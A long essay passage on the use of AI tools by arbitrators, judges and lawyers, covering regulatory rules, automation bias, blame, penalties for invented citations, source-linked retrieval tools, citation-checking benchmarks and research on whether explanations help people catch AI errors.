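Opacity does not usefully explain these failures. ChatGPT's users could easily have found that the cases did not exist, even though they could not see that it was inventing them. But the list contains only errors that somebody caught. If an arbitrator missed the letter suspending the time limit because a tool had not retrieved it, and nobody noticed, the error would not be on the list.

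### What the rules ask of the human

Ciarb, a professional body for arbitrators, states in guideline 8.4 of its AI guidelines that an arbitrator "shall assume responsibility for all aspects of an award" even if AI assisted with the decision (quoted by Webber Wentzel). This requirement makes clear who is responsible for errors but doesn't specify what arbitrators should check.

New York's courts are more specific. Their Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026, contains a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge has adopted it, everyone who files a document, including people without lawyers, must understand the "capabilities and limitations" of any AI tool they used, "carefully review" the text, and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. Signing the document certifies that the review took place, and a false certification can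 lead to sanctions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions another American rule change, requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The words "accurately cited" are useful because they plainly cover real cases that are described wrongly.

A different approach is to keep AI away from the tasks where review is hardest. A 2025 policy for New York's judges and court staff treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing. In Norway, the courts' administration has drafted guidance that would let judges use AI to summarize facts, proofread and check consistency. *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI* (Gräsberg, 2026) reports that the Norwegian bar association wants tighter limits. The association would accept AI for polishing a text that the judge has already finished, but not for drafting the court's assessment from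 the case file. It is concerned about automation bias, because a well-written draft that seems balanced can shape the judge's later analysis even if the judge meant to use it only as a tool. This objection applies even when a lookup would reveal no errors in the draft.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the companies that supply the tools. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, and point 8 includes AI meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also covers similar use in arbitration and other alternative dispute resolution. That wording appears to cover the memo on the late claim.

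Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category if they do not significantly threaten people's rights, for instance because they do not materially influence the decision. The exemption can apply to four kinds of system: those that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already completed, look for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment. It never applies to a system that profiles individuals. Software that translates exhibits or corrects a judge's grammar would probably qualify. The supplier first decides whether its system qualifies and must document its reasoning. It might call a research memo "preparatory", but a memo that concludes "too late" could easily influence the outcome, so a system that writes such memos would be a poor candidate for the exemption.

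The Act classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, and the companies behind ChatGPT and Perplexity did not build them specifically for judges. It is therefore less clear how the Act applies when a clerk uses one for court work, as in Mississippi.

For tools that do count as high-risk, Article 14 requires the supplier to make effective human oversight possible, which includes enabling the people who oversee the system to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a mismatch, because the supplier has to enable awareness but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the tool, from causes that include workload, motivation and how that organisation arranges the task. Article 26 requires the user's organisation to assign competent people to oversight,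 but only the supplier has an explicit duty about automation bias.

Awareness is also a modest goal, because a supplier could plausibly argue that an on-screen warning meets it. The experiment with permanent disclaimers suggests that such warnings do little to help people rely on AI appropriately. Laux and Ruschemeier expect enforcement to be difficult, because proving that bias affected a decision requires some idea of what the unbiased decision would have been. They suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

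None of this binds courts or arbitrators yet. The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

### Can people review well without error rates?

Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, went through that state's AI rules, policies, ethics opinions and training materials and found that lawyers are consistently instructed to understand the tool, verify its output and certify that they have done so. How much verification is enough depends on how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Williams argues that nobody has adequate evidence on any of these for legal AI. The state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available, but still tells lawyers to vet their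 tools for reliability.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, lets lawyers verify less when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis" for relying on a tool. But a lawyer who has used a tool many times to summarise short documents might then ask it to draft arguments from a much larger set of long ones. The earlier successes are poor evidence about the new task, and the lawyer may not realise it.

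According to Williams, courts and law firms fill the gap with written policies, required training and records that a review took place. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case, a law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed documents containing invented material. The court ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI. Williams interprets this as a failure of the policy, which required verification but didn't specify how much.

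That reading seems too generous to the lawyer. Nobody needs an error rate to know they should look up every case in a brief, and Williams accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task with adequate software to support it. The criticism is much stronger for tasks that no one can fully check. An arbitrator deciding whether to let a tool search several thousand emails for a letter suspending the time limit has to know how often the tool misses such letters. Without that figure, "carefully review" means either reading all the emails or accepting a risk of unknown size.

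It is possible to produce such figures. Before generative AI, courts already accepted software that sorts litigation documents into relevant and irrelevant. Its users can estimate recall, the share of relevant documents it finds, by having lawyers read a sample. For example, if the lawyers find 50 relevant documents in a random sample and the software had flagged 45 of them, its estimated recall is 90%. This works because the set of documents is fixed and people can agree on what counts as relevant. Williams thinks generated documents are much harder to measure, since each is unique and judging one may take as much work as writing it. That is true of a draft award, but the search for the letter is closer to sorting documents, so a tribunal could test the tool by planting similar letters in a file and counting how many it finds.

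Published error rates might also discourage checking, because Dell'Acqua's model predicts that people who learn a tool is rarely wrong will stop checking it. When a check takes little effort, as with case names, requiring it every time is safer than adjusting the requirement to the tool's record.

### Who takes the blame?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. An agency can answer any objection by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, while the officials who bought the tool and the company that sold it largely escape it. Green would require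 an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that there is evidence people can oversee it in the way proposed.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As a "moral crumple zone", the operator protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

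The idea of a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, fits some legal errors better than others. A lawyer who files an invented case had full control, because a search would have taken a minute, so it is fair to hold that lawyer responsible. The idea fits much better when a tool leaves out a letter that nobody could find without rereading the file. If a court buys such a tool to save its judges from reading the file, and then blames a judge for not having read it, it has used that judge as a crumple zone. The same would be true if it blamed a law clerk whose workload was set on the assumption that the tool does the reading.

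Green studied governments, which often choose a tool and impose it on their staff. Many arbitrators choose their own tools and set their own timetable, so the complaint about shifted blame applies less to them. The complaint about legitimacy still applies, because a losing party who objects to an AI-drafted award will hear that the arbitrator reviewed it but usually cannot find out how.

### Do penalties change what people do?

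Those who think responsibility makes people verify can reply that its effects take time. In early 2023 hardly any lawyers had heard of a chatbot inventing a case, whereas now almost all have, and penalties have grown. Bloomberg Government reported that in April 2025 a New York judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. That December an Oregon court fined a lawyer $15,500, and an Illinois court ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay their opponents $59,500. Opponents who find fake citations can now ask for the cost of finding them, which gives them a reason to look.

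*Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) describes research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. It fell from a high level, as American courts alone had 574 cases in the first half of the year, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Lawyers may be checking more, but we can't tell from the count, because newer tools may invent fewer precedents, judges may have stopped writing decisions about an error that no longer surprises them, and decisions can take months to come to a researcher's attention.

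*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students, which gives limited evidence about the link between knowing the penalty for submitting invented cases and checking AI output. Of these students, 81.6% knew that submitting such cases to an Indian court can lead to punishment for contempt, yet 52.6% said they only sometimes cross-checked AI output. Even if all the students who did not know about contempt were among that 52.6%, at least 34% of the sample knew the risk and still checked only sometimes.

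Students who had come across fake citations several times rated their own verification at 4.2 out of 5 on average, against 2.8 for those who had never seen one. John and colleagues suggest that the encounters made students more careful, but acknowledge that their data cannot establish this. It is just as plausible that students who check more citations find more fakes. The sample was not random and the answers were self-reported. Most students have also never signed a court filing, and someone who could lose a licence may behave differently.

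A rough calculation shows what penalties can be expected to achieve. Setting aside conscience and reputation, a lawyer gains from checking a brief if

chance of an error × chance that someone catches it × penalty > cost of checking.

Suppose that looking up 20 cases takes an hour of the lawyer's time, worth $300, that 5% of AI-drafted briefs contain an invented case, and that opponents and judges catch 80% of those. With a $5,000 penalty, skipping the check costs the lawyer an average of $200 per brief, so skipping is cheaper than checking. With a $59,500 penalty, the average rises to $2,380, and checking is clearly worthwhile. So larger fines could well reduce the number of invented cases, and the defenders are probably right about that type of error.

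The expected penalty is much smaller for an omission. Suppose that 5% of briefs leave out a decisive case, but opponents and judges recognise only 2% of these omissions as the result of careless AI use. The same $59,500 penalty then averages $59.50 per brief, while repeating the research by hand might take a full day. The penalty would have to be about 40 times as large to have the same effect as it does on invented cases, and even then it would have to outweigh the much longer time needed for checking.

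## What can a link to a source show, and what can it not?

Larger fines make skipping a check more expensive. Source-linked tools try to make the check quicker, so that even a busy arbitrator has little reason to skip it. Their answers link to the documents or passages that should support each statement, so a reader who doubts a sentence can open the source with one click instead of spending ten minutes looking for it.

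### How the links get there

Suppose the arbitrator asks such a tool whether the claim is late. The tool goes through four steps:

1. It searches a collection, such as a database of cases or the documents in the arbitration. Many tools turn the question into a vector and look for passages with similar vectors, which can find relevant text even when the wording differs.
2. It picks the most promising passages and copies them into the prompt, next to the question.
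3. A language model writes the answer one token at a time, as usual, but with those passages in front of it.
4. The tool attaches links from statements in the answer to the documents it found.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Magesh, Surani and colleagues compare it to an open-book exam in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). A model working from memory may give a plausible but wrong year for an obscure case, while retrieval puts the year in the prompt. Newer legal products from Google and Anthropic also draw on connected outside databases, according to Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles*.

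The writing step is as opaque as before, but a link lets the arbitrator check whether the source supports what the model wrote, which is the kind of judgment lawyers spend years learning to make. The arbitrator no longer has to ask why the model wrote it, a question that has no usable answer.

Retrieval also makes part of the process visible. The three commercial tools that Magesh and colleagues tested all listed the documents they had retrieved, though not the exact passages given to the model. The researchers could often tell whether an error came from the search or the writing by comparing the list with the answer.

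### Four checks on one statement

Suppose that only the respondent signed the January 2022 letter suspending the time limit. The tool's memo states that an agreement to suspend a limitation period has no effect unless both parties sign it. The memo links this statement to paragraph 41 of an imaginary judgment, *Marlow v Tennant*, and quotes the words "a standstill agreement requires the signature of both parties". If that is the law, the letter has no effect and the claim is late.

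**Does the source exist?** The arbitrator can check this in seconds by clicking the link and seeing whether the judgment opens. A tool that can link only to documents in its own database will nearly always pass this check. A model that writes citations from memory is less dependable. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were to cases that did not exist or had a different name. The figure fell to 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

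Even a legal database can contain a fake case. UNC Law Library recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both loaded the full text of one of ChatGPT's invented opinions after the judge in *Mata* attached it to the sanctions ruling. They added links from it to other fake cases, but removed the text within days. Both have also occasionally linked a fake case name to the real case with the same citation, which anyone who reads the title of the page that opens will notice.

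**Does it say what is quoted?** The arbitrator searches the judgment for the quoted words and finds them in paragraph 41, which takes about a minute. The same check would have helped in *Cork v Smith*, an English insolvency case described in Mondaq's *A Message To (Young) Lawyers*. A judge asked a law firm what power the court had to release a liquidator from liability. The firm cited a real rule and appeared to quote it, but the judge looked it up and found no such power. The firm then explained that the wording was its own summary of several sub-rules.

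**Does it support the statement?** The arbitrator has to read the judgment to find out, which might take twenty minutes. The quoted words come from paragraph 41, which begins "The respondent submits that", so they are one side's argument. The judge rejects that argument in paragraph 58, holding that only the party giving up the time-limit defence needs to sign. The case exists and the quotation is exact, but the judge decided the opposite of what the memo states.

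This is a misgrounded citation, meaning the source is real but does not support the statement attached to it. The statement may still be true. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly reports a constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. They also found real errors much like the one in *Marlow*. Westlaw's tool attributed a defendant's position to the court that was only describing it. Lexis's tool described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

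**Is anything important missing?** Suppose the judge in *Marlow* had accepted the argument, so the memo passed the first three checks. An appeal court might still have overruled *Marlow* two years later, or the parties' contract might provide that an exchange of emails is enough to suspend time. The arbitrator would learn neither fact by reading all of *Marlow*, and no amount of time spent on this check guarantees that it is complete.

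| Question | What the arbitrator has to do | How far the link helps |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Click | Almost completely |
| Does it say what is quoted? | Search for the words | A great deal |
| Does it support the statement? | Read enough to understand the passage | It shows where to start |
| Is anything important missing? | Search again, beyond the linked documents | Not at all |

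A link connects a statement in the answer to a document the tool found. If the tool missed a relevant document, or found it and left it out, there is nothing to attach a link to, and adding more links to the answer doesn't fix the omission. Some statements can't have a useful link at all, such as the memo's statement that nothing suspended the limitation period.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a standard that covers the last two checks. Evaluators would judge whether an authority supports a statement given the jurisdiction, date, stage of proceedings and status of the source, and would count the authorities an answer omitted as well as those it offered. Rule-makers have so far focused on the easier checks. A proposed Texas rule would have anyone who signs a filing represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated,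 according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). That roughly covers the first three checks. An older ethics rule requires American lawyers to disclose controlling authority against their client, but only if they know about it, and a lawyer whose tool missed the case may not.

Vendors do promise completeness. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw's advertising for a tool that compares the statutes of all fifty US states and delivers "comprehensive reports". A reader would see at once if such a report had only 49 rows, but not if the row for Ohio was based on only one of two relevant statutes.

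### When the answer comes before its source

A link to a source doesn't establish that the answer came from that source, although people naturally assume it did and are often right. Some tools may write the text first and then look for documents to cite. Even when the passages are in the prompt from the start, the model may follow a general rule that appeared thousands of times in its training data instead of the special rule in one of those passages, and the tool may still cite that passage.

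Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool added citations in a second pass. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. One answer described an exception to a doctrine about the powers of courts of equity, using words from a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue. The case appeared in the search results below the answer, but the sentence had no link. They think the software blocked citations to cases carrying Westlaw's red warning flag but did not stop the model from using their text. If so, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the answer removed the link from the sentence that most needed checking.

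For the third check, it doesn't matter whether the tool found paragraph 41 before or after writing the statement. The paragraph can support the statement either way, just as precedents can support a judge's ruling even if the judge chose the outcome first.

For omissions, however, the order probably matters, because software that starts from a finished sentence and looks for support will tend to return documents that agree with it. The appeal decision that overruled *Marlow* would be a poor match for "both parties must sign". An arbitrator who sees three links after that sentence may mistake them for the results of a neutral search of the law.

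### How often do source-linked tools get it wrong?

The best-known measurement is now mostly of historical interest. Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing three commercial tools on them between March and May 2024. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. Lawyers and researchers scored every answer by hand. A separate scorer re-marked 48 of the answers and agreed 85% of the time.

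They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted it as incomplete if it was a refusal, missed the point of the question or gave no sources.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | more than one in six |

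GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval helped, but much less than vendors' advertising implied. LexisNexis had promised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was accurate only in that the links led to real documents. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, later dropped its claim to avoid hallucinations and told users to verify everything, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*.

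Magesh and colleagues' 17–33% range covers responses with false statements or real cases that don't support the point, as well as those with fabricated citations. Most of the examples they print are of the first two kinds. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) misreports the range as the share of responses with "fabricated citations". It therefore cites a real study for a claim the study doesn't support, and a link to the study would not have prevented the error. The range also doesn't estimate how often lawyers get bad answers in practice, because the researchers deliberately made the questions hard.

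The causes of the hallucinations matter more for the four checks than the totals do. For Westlaw's tool, 61% of the hallucinated answers involved a reasoning error, such as misreading a case it had correctly retrieved, and 20% involved a poor search. For Lexis+ AI, 47% involved a poor search and 28% a reasoning error. (An answer could have more than one cause.) A lawyer who clicks the link has a good chance of catching a misread case, because the right text is on the screen. After a poor search, the lawyer may discover that the linked case is irrelevant, but still has to find the one the tool should have used.

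All of these products have changed since. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a newer comparison, *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. According to LLRX, ChatGPT was accurate 80% of the time and the specialist tools 78–81%. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that all four scored higher than a control group of lawyers but had trouble with questions that covered several jurisdictions. These results suggest that by 2025 a specialist tool's advantage over a good chatbot was no longer mainly accuracy. But Magesh and colleagues used a different scoring method, so the two sets of figures can't be compared to measure progress. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* also points out that the market leaders were missing,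 so the comparison can't show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved.

Court decisions show that errors still get through, but not how often. In April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025 (LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* discusses the case). According to *Commit or Abstain?*, another federal court dealt in October 2026 with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

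### A trial with law students

A tool's own error rate leaves out the person who uses it. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, measured the finished work instead, in a randomised trial that they first released in 2025. In the autumn of 2024, 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as writing a memo, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with Vincent AI, a source-linked legal tool, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering but had no legal database. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main results:

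| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, on four of the six tasks | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Reduction in time, on five of the six tasks | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in all the finished work | 3 | 11 |

Needham (2025) reports in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that students using Vincent AI, a source-linked tool, had hallucinations in their work about as often as students without AI. A reasoning model deepened the legal analysis on three tasks, but Vincent AI did not. Quality improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed.

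The difference between three and eleven errors is encouraging for source links, but the numbers are small. If the two tools were equally prone to errors, and the errors were independent, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 6% of the time. It is also unclear what the links contributed. Vincent AI may have produced fewer false statements in the first place, or it may have produced as many and made them easier for students to find and remove. Only the second would show that links improve human review.

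The hallucination count also misses omissions, which matter to an arbitrator. A memo that leaves out the decisive case might lose marks for accuracy or analysis, but it would not be among the three or the eleven.

### Can software do the checking?

If reading every linked case takes too long, a second AI system could read them and flag suspicious citations. Recall is the share of real errors that this checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. A checker that flags every citation has perfect recall but very poor precision.

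Liu and colleagues, at Princeton, built a test of 1,300 short texts. A thousand were excerpts from appeal briefs that lawyers filed before 2022, when AI-written citations were unlikely. The researchers planted errors in half of these. They invented citations, swapped case names, changed page numbers, altered a word or two in quotations, and rewrote what a case had decided. The other 300 were AI-written summaries of what cases held, which the researchers checked by hand. Each checking system could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Most were limited to 30 steps per excerpt.

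GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%. The study combines the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 55.0% for GPT-5. The formula pulls the score towards the lower of the two numbers, so a checker can't earn a high one by flagging everything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, scored 68.8%, the best result, with 62.8% recall and 76.1% precision.

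At these rates, GPT-5 would catch about 84 of every 100 errors in a set of filings. Only 40.8% of its flags are correct, so it would raise about 207 flags in total (84.4 / 0.408), of which about 122 would be false alarms.

| Per 100 real errors | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 84 | 63 |
| Missed | 16 | 37 |
| False alarms | 122 | 20 |

Which is better depends on how much work a false alarm creates. If a lawyer needs five minutes to open a case and clear a flag, each extra error that GPT-5 catches takes about 24 minutes of work, which is a small burden compared with a $59,500 penalty.

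But the benchmark contains far more errors than a typical brief. If errors were a tenth as common and GPT-5 wrongly flagged good citations at the same rate, it would catch 8 errors and raise about 122 false alarms. About one flag in fifteen would be real, and each extra error caught would take about four hours.

Many false alarms come from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, flagged 66% of them as errors, while GPT-5 looked for other evidence and flagged 25%. A checker with access to Westlaw or Lexis should do better. Canada has fewer gaps because CanLII, a free public database, covers nearly all recent judgments. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

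Recall also varies with the type of error. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbering.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the statement, so lack of access to the text could not explain their errors. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs and altered them. The easier alterations pointed to an unrelated case, and the harder ones pointed to the wrong page of the right case. Across 14 model set-ups, the models caught 93–100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

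Models that caught more of the wrong pages often did so by distrusting good citations as well. On court opinions, the results included:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Good citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% |

Telling GPT-5 explicitly to check the page raised its catch rate to 68.8%, but it also flagged more good citations, 16.9% instead of 11.6%.

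A wrong page number in a real brief may be a harmless slip, and three legal analysts who reviewed a sample of Verma's test items disagreed with the intended answer 12–16% of the time. Still, in the cases they missed, the models seemed to treat a page on the same dispute as support for the statement, a mistake that hurried humans also make. In one case, a brief quoted a court on reading statements in context, and the damaged citation led to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and asserted that the page "explicitly says" something close to the quotation. It made similar claims about text that was not there in about two-thirds of its misses.

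An ordinary word search is a simpler way to do the second of the four checks. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page and the brief had quoted the source, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. A search that allowed for ellipses and brackets would have flagged nearly all of those cases. Courts and firms could therefore use conventional software to check that sources exist and quotations match, and reserve language models for checking whether a source supports the claim, which a word search can't do.

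When one opaque model is used to check another, a person can still open the cited page. This stops the kind of regress that Durán and Jongsma described, in which each program needs another program to show that it is reliable. But it does so only for the citations that somebody opens, and a confident false explanation from the checking model gives the lawyer a reason not to open them.

### Searching for what is missing

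Both benchmarks work by damaging something on the page, so neither tests for omissions.

A citator can narrow the gap. It lists later cases that cite an earlier one and warns if a court has overruled it, so it would have found the appeal decision in the *Marlow* example. CourtListener has no such warnings, so a checker that relies on it could approve an accurate citation to an overruled case. Even a citator works only from a case the lawyer already has. It can't find a clause in the contract or a separate line of authority that never mentions *Marlow*.

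Omissions are easier to find when the source material is limited. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats errors in AI summaries of witness testimony as inevitable and focuses on showing the reader what a summary left out and which of its claims lack support. Software can compare a summary with the whole of a 200-page transcript. Nobody can compare a research memo with all of English law, but an arbitration file of several thousand emails is more like the transcript.

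The arbitrator can also ask the tool for the best authority against its answer. This starts a new search with different words, which might find the case overruling *Marlow* that the first search missed. But both searches use the same software and the same collection, so neither can find a letter that is missing from the collection.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that citations alone don't give users adequate access to the basis of an answer. Users also need to understand why the system selected a source and be able to challenge the result. For a negative statement such as "nothing suspended the limitation period", the tool could link to a record of its search instead of a document. The record could list the folders the tool searched, the terms it used, the number of documents it opened and the files it could not read. This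 would not prove that no letter exists, but it could show the arbitrator that the search covered the emails and skipped a folder of scanned correspondence from January 2022.

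## Which helps people catch errors, explanations or source passages?

A record of what the tool searched explains part of what it did. Critics of opaque AI also want to see why the model wrote what it wrote. They expect this to help people catch errors. For example, an arbitrator who could see that the model did not use the notice of arbitration would know not to trust the filing date it gave.

Researchers have tested this expectation many times, but they use "explanation" for two different things. Some show people an attempt at a model explanation, such as a chart of the factors that most influenced the output. Others show a justification, which is text that argues for the answer.

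### When explanations made no difference

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. On some tasks it highlighted the words that had influenced it, and on others it gave a written rationale. People and AI together did better than either alone, but the explanations didn't increase this improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

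This result is typical. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) collected 29 comparisons of this kind. In 21 of them, the person with the AI and its explanation did no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In three more, they did better, but it was unclear whether the explanation had helped. Only five showed a clear benefit from the explanation. Cau and Spano (2025) still considered the evidence inconclusive for explanations that show which features influenced the output.

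Buijsman doubts that we can learn much from these experiments about the value of understanding a model. In several of them, people who had seen the explanations were no better at predicting what the model would do next, so the explanations probably hadn't helped them understand it. That is a reasonable defence of explanation as an ideal, but it also means that the usual methods of explanation don't produce understanding.

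A recent parole experiment had a more positive result. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 members of the American public to grant or deny parole to people whose records showed whether they later reoffended. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. By design, the AI was right half the time.

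| | No AI | AI advice | AI advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Right decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.85% | 56.61% |
| Accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |

The chart did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (p = 0.305, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 30% of the time). It gave them little reason to change, because it described the tool's general bias, which doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is right, and its figures came from a random number generator.

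Daish and colleagues emphasise the last row, which appears to show that the chart made people fairer. But participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as alone, and chance produces larger gaps in smaller samples. For example, an unbiased person who judged 60% of all candidates correctly might be right about three of four white candidates and two of four Black ones, a gap of 25 points. If each decision is independent, such a person's average gap would be about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The researchers concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but this calculation suggests that those numbers could account for the whole improvement.

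### Why a drawn route helps and a highlighted word often doesn't

Fok and Weld think an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without more information, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall, while finding the route themselves might take several minutes.

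The same type of explanation can let people check an AI's answer on one task but not on another. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI answers "Ulm", it can highlight the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, which confirms the answer. But if the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the classification is right, because the review may go on to call the film terrible. The highlights could accurately show what influenced the AI even if its answer was wrong.

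For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore care less about whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its output. A reason made up afterwards is useful if the reader can check it, while a complete list of the model's weights is faithful but useless for checking the output.

In Fok and Weld's collection, all five clear successes involved explanations that let people verify the answer, and none of the failures did. The fit is impressive, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known. Written rationales appear in both groups, so another reader might have sorted some of them differently.

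When verification is cheap, even a poor tool can help. Suppose that a person can always tell whether the tool is right, and otherwise answers alone. If a is the tool's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy on the questions the tool gets wrong, then

accuracy of the pair = a + (1 − a) × h.

In Fok and Weld's example, a tool that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, the same person would reach 98%. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 30% of the errors and rejected one right answer in twenty, reached only 88.5% with an equally accurate tool.

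This approach stops working when the claim to check is that something doesn't exist. In the maze, a valid route proves that there is a way out, but a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there isn't one. Likewise, in the limitation memo, a letter can prove that the parties suspended the time limit, but no single passage can prove that nothing suspended it.

When people can't verify an AI's answer, Fok and Weld think they should rely on whichever is more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. They object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, because nobody can apply it until the outcome is known. It is sensible for a person who is right 60% of the time to defer to a tool that is right 99.999% of the time, even when the tool turns out to be wrong. This is good advice for someone who only wants the right answer,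 but arbitrators also have a duty to decide for themselves.

### When explanations reduced over-reliance

If the account is correct, people should catch more errors when an explanation is easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), using mazes and a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Across five studies with 731 participants, they varied the difficulty of the maze and of the explanation, and the reward for a right answer.

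Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, because following the AI's explanation was then much less work than solving the maze. When the explanation was hard to follow, people used it less and relied on the AI more. Higher bonuses also made them more careful. People gave up some of their pay for an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. These results fit Dell'Acqua's model, in which people check when the expected benefit outweighs the effort. The explanations helped even though they could not have described how a real model worked, since the AI was simulated.

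Another approach is to make people do more of the thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs on 199 participants that forced them to engage with explanations instead of just seeing them. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. This is a problem for a company that wants lawyers to buy its tool.

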